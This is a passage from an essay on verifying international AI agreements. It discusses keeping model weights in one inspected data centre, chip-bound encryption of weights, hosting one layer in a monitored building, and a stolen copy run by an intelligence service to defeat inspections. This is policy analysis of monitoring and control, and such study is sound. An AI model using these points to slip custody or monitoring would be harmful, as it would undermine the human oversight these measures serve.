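Custody of the weights would help with several of these problems. If a model never leaves one guarded data centre, inspectors can watch that building instead of searching for every machine that might be running a copy. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to monitor inference. They also discuss encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. A more speculative option they discuss is to run one essential layer of the model in a monitored building and the rest elsewhere.

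Developers already have a reason to guard their weights, so custody is less of a burden on them than many other measures. They would still have to let foreign inspectors into a building that contains their most valuable secrets to confirm that the security works. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites so that inspections expose less.

Custody also makes expiry dates useful, because if a new scaffold takes a guarded model over the line, the model's owner can shut it down or restrict who uses it. Once the developer has published the weights, a new test can only warn people. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore recommends thorough elicitation before any open release, and concedes that a developer who can't tell what others will get a model to do has a good reason to restrict access.

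Theft undermines custody even if no one openly breaks the agreement. An owner could declare in good faith that every copy of its model was in one building, and inspectors could find nothing wrong there, while a foreign intelligence service ran a stolen copy on a hundred chips in a shipping container. The service would know the declaration was false but could not correct it without revealing that it had the weights.
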